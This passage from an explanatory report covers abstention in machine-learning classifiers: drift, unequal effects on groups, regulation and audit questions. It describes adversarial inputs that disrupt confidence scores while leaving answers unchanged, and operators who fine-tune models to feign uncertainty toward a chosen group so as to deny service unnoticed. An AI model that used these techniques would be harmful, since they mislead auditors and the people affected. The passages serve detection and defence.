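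*Withdrawal* is the safer choice if errors are equally common at all scores, because changing the threshold then leaves the error rate at 5%. If the team can trace the errors to one source, it may only need to withdraw the model for that source. In the scanner example, sending all scans from the new machine to radiologists would return the error rate to 2%, and the system would answer 72% of scans instead of 80%.

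A monthly sample of 300 is too small to tell these patterns apart reliably. About 150 of the sampled answers would score above 0.98, and the team would expect two errors among them in the first pattern and seven or eight in the second. After an alarm, the team should label more cases, then test any new threshold on labels that were not used to choose it.

Retraining can fix the model itself, but Saria and Subbaswamy warn that continuous learning can create feedback loops. For instance, if doctors follow a model's wrong reports and the hospital stores their decisions as correct labels, retraining will reinforce the errors. An updated model also needs a new threshold, because its scores may mean something different.

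### Unequal effects on groups

Abstention can lower the overall error rate while making the system worse for some people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five image and text datasets. In one language task, the confidence threshold was raised until the model answered half of all inputs. Accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. When the task was to classify hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

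The models had learned shortcuts that worked for most people. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model can learn to recognise the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, and these patients matter most because they may be undiagnosed. A confidence threshold does not remove these errors if the model is confident that a patient without a tube is healthy.

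Jones and colleagues explain the effect with a *margin*, which is the confidence score, made negative if the answer is wrong. A threshold of 1 withholds every answer with a margin between −1 and 1. Suppose the margins for three groups of 1,000 people follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and different averages.

| Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Answers given | Right answers among them | Accuracy with abstention |
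|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 523 | 500 | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 332 | 227 | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 332 | 106 | 32% |

Overall accuracy rises from 61% to 70%, but the gap between the first two groups grows from 24 to 27 percentage points, and accuracy for the third group falls. The system also declines about two thirds of cases in the second and third groups, compared with about half in the first.

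Jones and colleagues proved that, for a large family of symmetric margin distributions, a stricter threshold raises a group's accuracy if more than half of its answers were initially right and lowers it if fewer were. They also compared each real system with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them across groups at random. The real systems did substantially worse for the worst group.

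One remedy is to make the classifier similarly accurate across groups before adding abstention. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* trains the model to minimise the loss for whichever group currently has the highest loss. Accuracy for the worst group consistently rose as models trained this way abstained more often, although small gaps remained on two datasets. The method requires developers to know which group each training example belongs to.

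Separate thresholds for each group are easier to add to a finished model, but they cannot fix a poor ranking. In the example, a threshold of 3 for the second group would raise its accuracy to only 84%, and the system would answer fewer than 1 in 200 of that group's cases. For the third group, every stricter threshold lowers accuracy.

### Inputs altered to change confidence

An attacker can damage a system's confidence scores without changing any of its answers. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made tiny changes to images that lowered the model's confidence when it was right and raised it when it was wrong. After one such attack, a network was more confident when it labeled a pair of binoculars a tank than when it labeled a real tank correctly. In the strongest attack on that network, about 20% of its most confident predictions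 were wrong.

An attack that leaves the model's answer unchanged requires smaller changes to the input than one that alters the answer, because it does not have to push the input across the boundary between two classes. It worked against plain softmax, ensembles, dropout sampling and SelectiveNet. Attacking many inputs is harder because the attacker needs to know their correct labels.

A team that monitors only overall accuracy would not notice an attack that changes only how predictions are ranked. In the earlier example of ten ranked predictions, moving both errors to the top of the list leaves accuracy at 80%. But if the system answers only the top five, it gets two wrong instead of one. Tracking the error rate among accepted cases would therefore reveal a large attack, provided that the labelled sample includes the altered inputs.

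### False uncertainty used to deny service

The operator can also misuse abstention. A lender that wants to avoid certain applicants could train its model to give low-confidence predictions for them, then send them through a slow and demanding review. It would issue few outright rejections, so a regulator might see no discrimination. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) showed that an operator can do this without reducing the accuracy of the model's answers.

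They fine-tuned models to give the right class only a slight advantage for members of a chosen group. With two classes, for example, the right one might get a probability of about 0.6, which keeps the answer correct but falls below a threshold of 0.8. The table shows three of their tests.

| Task | Group made uncertain | Accuracy, before and after | Calibration error, before and after | Audit time per example |
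|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under-35s with low credit scores seeking home-improvement loans | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.009, 0.029 | 0.42 seconds |
| Income | Married people in professional jobs | 85.0%, 84.9% | 0.011, 0.023 | 0.73 seconds |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 56.9%, 57.0% | 0.067, 0.173 | 333 seconds |

Accuracy hardly changed, but calibration got worse because the model was now right much more often than its confidence implied. The proposed audit looks for this mismatch using a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method for proving a fact about hidden data without revealing the data, so the operator doesn't have to disclose its model.

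1. The operator commits to a particular model, so that it cannot substitute another during the audit.
2. It proves that this model produced the confidence scores for a set of reference cases, preferably chosen by the auditor.
3. The protocol computes the calibration error in each confidence bin.
4. The auditor learns only whether this error is below an agreed limit in every bin.

At the speeds in the table, an audit with 1,000 reference cases would take about seven minutes for the loan model but nearly four days for the age model.

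The reference cases must include enough members of the affected group. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more of these members, the manipulation became harder to detect. A failed audit does not prove bad intent, because models can become miscalibrated by accident. An operator could also pass the audit and still discriminate by applying a higher threshold to some people, since the audit tests only the scores and not how the operator uses them.

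Reviewers' decisions on declined cases provide another check. In the loan test, the manipulated model's predictions were correct for 94% of the targeted applicants. If a lender declines to decide such cases automatically and its model turns out to be right on nearly all of them, the lender should have to explain why it withheld the answers.

### Guarantees for altered inputs

*Reliable learning in challenging environments*, by Balcan, Hanneke and colleagues, describes a system that can guarantee individual answers even if someone may have altered the input. It builds on El-Yaniv and Wiener's method of answering only where all the remaining hypotheses agree. This *robustly reliable learner* also returns a *reliability radius* with its answer, which is correct as long as the input has moved by less than that distance from its original value.

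Suppose a disease depends on a single cut-off in a blood value. In the training data, everyone with a value up to 3 is healthy and everyone with a value of 5 or more is ill, so the true cut-off lies somewhere between 3 and 5.

- At a value of 7, every possible cut-off gives "ill". The nearest value at which they might disagree is 5, so the reliability radius is 2.
- At a value of 4, some cut-offs give "ill" and others "healthy", so the system abstains.
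- If someone changes a value from 4.5 to 7, the change is larger than the radius and the guarantee does not apply.

This guarantee is stronger than *certified robustness*, which ensures only that small changes to the input will not alter the answer, so a classifier that calls everyone healthy is perfectly robust. Balcan and colleagues also prove that no other learner with the same guarantee can offer a larger radius at any input.

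The guarantee holds only if the true rule is among the hypotheses. If people with values above 10 were healthy, the system would still predict "ill" at 12, with a radius of 7. Training data with no values above 10 could not reveal the mistake. Real medical data also rarely fit any simple rule perfectly, although Balcan and colleagues outline an extension for cases where no hypothesis fits.

If the assumption holds, distribution shift cannot make a guaranteed answer wrong, but it can make such answers rare. A clinic whose patients mostly have values between 3 and 5 would get almost no answers. The paper's main examples are linear classifiers and classifiers with smooth boundaries, so its results are of little immediate use for assessing a large neural network.

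### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring, recruitment software and robot-assisted surgery as examples. Three of the Act's articles concern the reliability of outputs.

*Article 13* requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy users can expect, how the provider measured it and which known circumstances may affect it (European Commission page, text as of 27 July 2026). The instructions must also cover performance for specific groups "when appropriate" and, where applicable, explain how to interpret the output.

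The European Commission's page on *Article 14*, which covers human oversight, lists what the people overseeing a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate: understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it safely. For remote face recognition and similar systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt the police from this rule on the grounds that it is disproportionate, so it might not apply in a case like Robert Dillon's.

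*Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The European Commission's text of the article, as of April 2026, also requires providers to address feedback loops and protect against outsiders' attempts to alter a system's outputs or performance.

None of the three articles sets a maximum error rate or mentions abstention. A provider could therefore state its accuracy on all inputs but omit the error rate among the answers it releases, which is more useful to someone who receives an answer. The rules on attacks also don't clearly cover attacks on confidence scores. Article 15 describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err, but Galil and El-Yaniv's attack leaves the answer unchanged. The article's broader wording on outputs and performance may cover such an attack by an outsider, but a lender that induces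 false uncertainty in its own model is not an outsider. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies further legal problems in these provisions.

These requirements do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains:

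- They apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, biometrics and law enforcement.
- They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.
- Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate rule for systems that public authorities use.

The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after release. Under the original wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 72* (2024), they must actively collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), providers no longer have to follow an official template for their monitoring plans. The amendment also lets more companies process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct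 bias. This could help a team measure how often a system abstains for people of different ethnicities or health statuses, which requires knowing who belongs to each group.

The monitoring duty may already apply to some products. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists it as having applied to certain product categories since 2 August 2026. A manufacturer should check whether the postponement covers its category.

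### US guidance on medical devices

In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued non-binding guidance on *predetermined change control plans* for AI-enabled medical devices. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes how it intends to change a model, how it will test each change and what effects the changes might have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A plan could, for example, set out when and how to recalibrate a model.

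Draft guidance from January 2025 covers the whole life of a device, including performance in different patient groups, information for users and monitoring after release. Neither document sets one acceptable error rate for all devices, since the harm of an error depends on what the device is for.

### Questions for a developer

Someone assessing a system should ask for evidence that a third party could check. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* guide, for example, lists documented accuracy, error rates and limits, along with reports of tests under difficult conditions. The questions below also cover abstention and the people who work with the system.

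| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| How often are the released answers wrong? | Error rate and coverage at the threshold in use, with the number of labelled cases and an upper bound |
| Why is the threshold where it is? | A written cost ratio or error limit, with the name of whoever approved it |
| Will it work here? | Results on recent cases from this site, including the difficult ones |
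| What happens with unfamiliar inputs? | Tests on named kinds of unfamiliar input, with the number of false alarms expected in use |
| Does abstention help every group? | Accuracy and coverage for each group, with and without abstention |
| Who handles the declined cases? | Reviewers' accuracy on those cases, their daily capacity and the length of the queue |
| Do users notice wrong answers? | A trial with the intended users that includes wrong outputs |
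| Are the abstentions justified? | The share of withheld answers that were right, by group, and a calibration audit on cases the operator did not choose |
| Can someone manipulate the confidence scores? | Error rates among accepted cases after tests with altered inputs |
| What does any guarantee assume? | A list of the assumptions, with tests of those that data can check |
| When would you change or withdraw the system? | Written alarm levels, results of recent monthly samples and a tested fallback |
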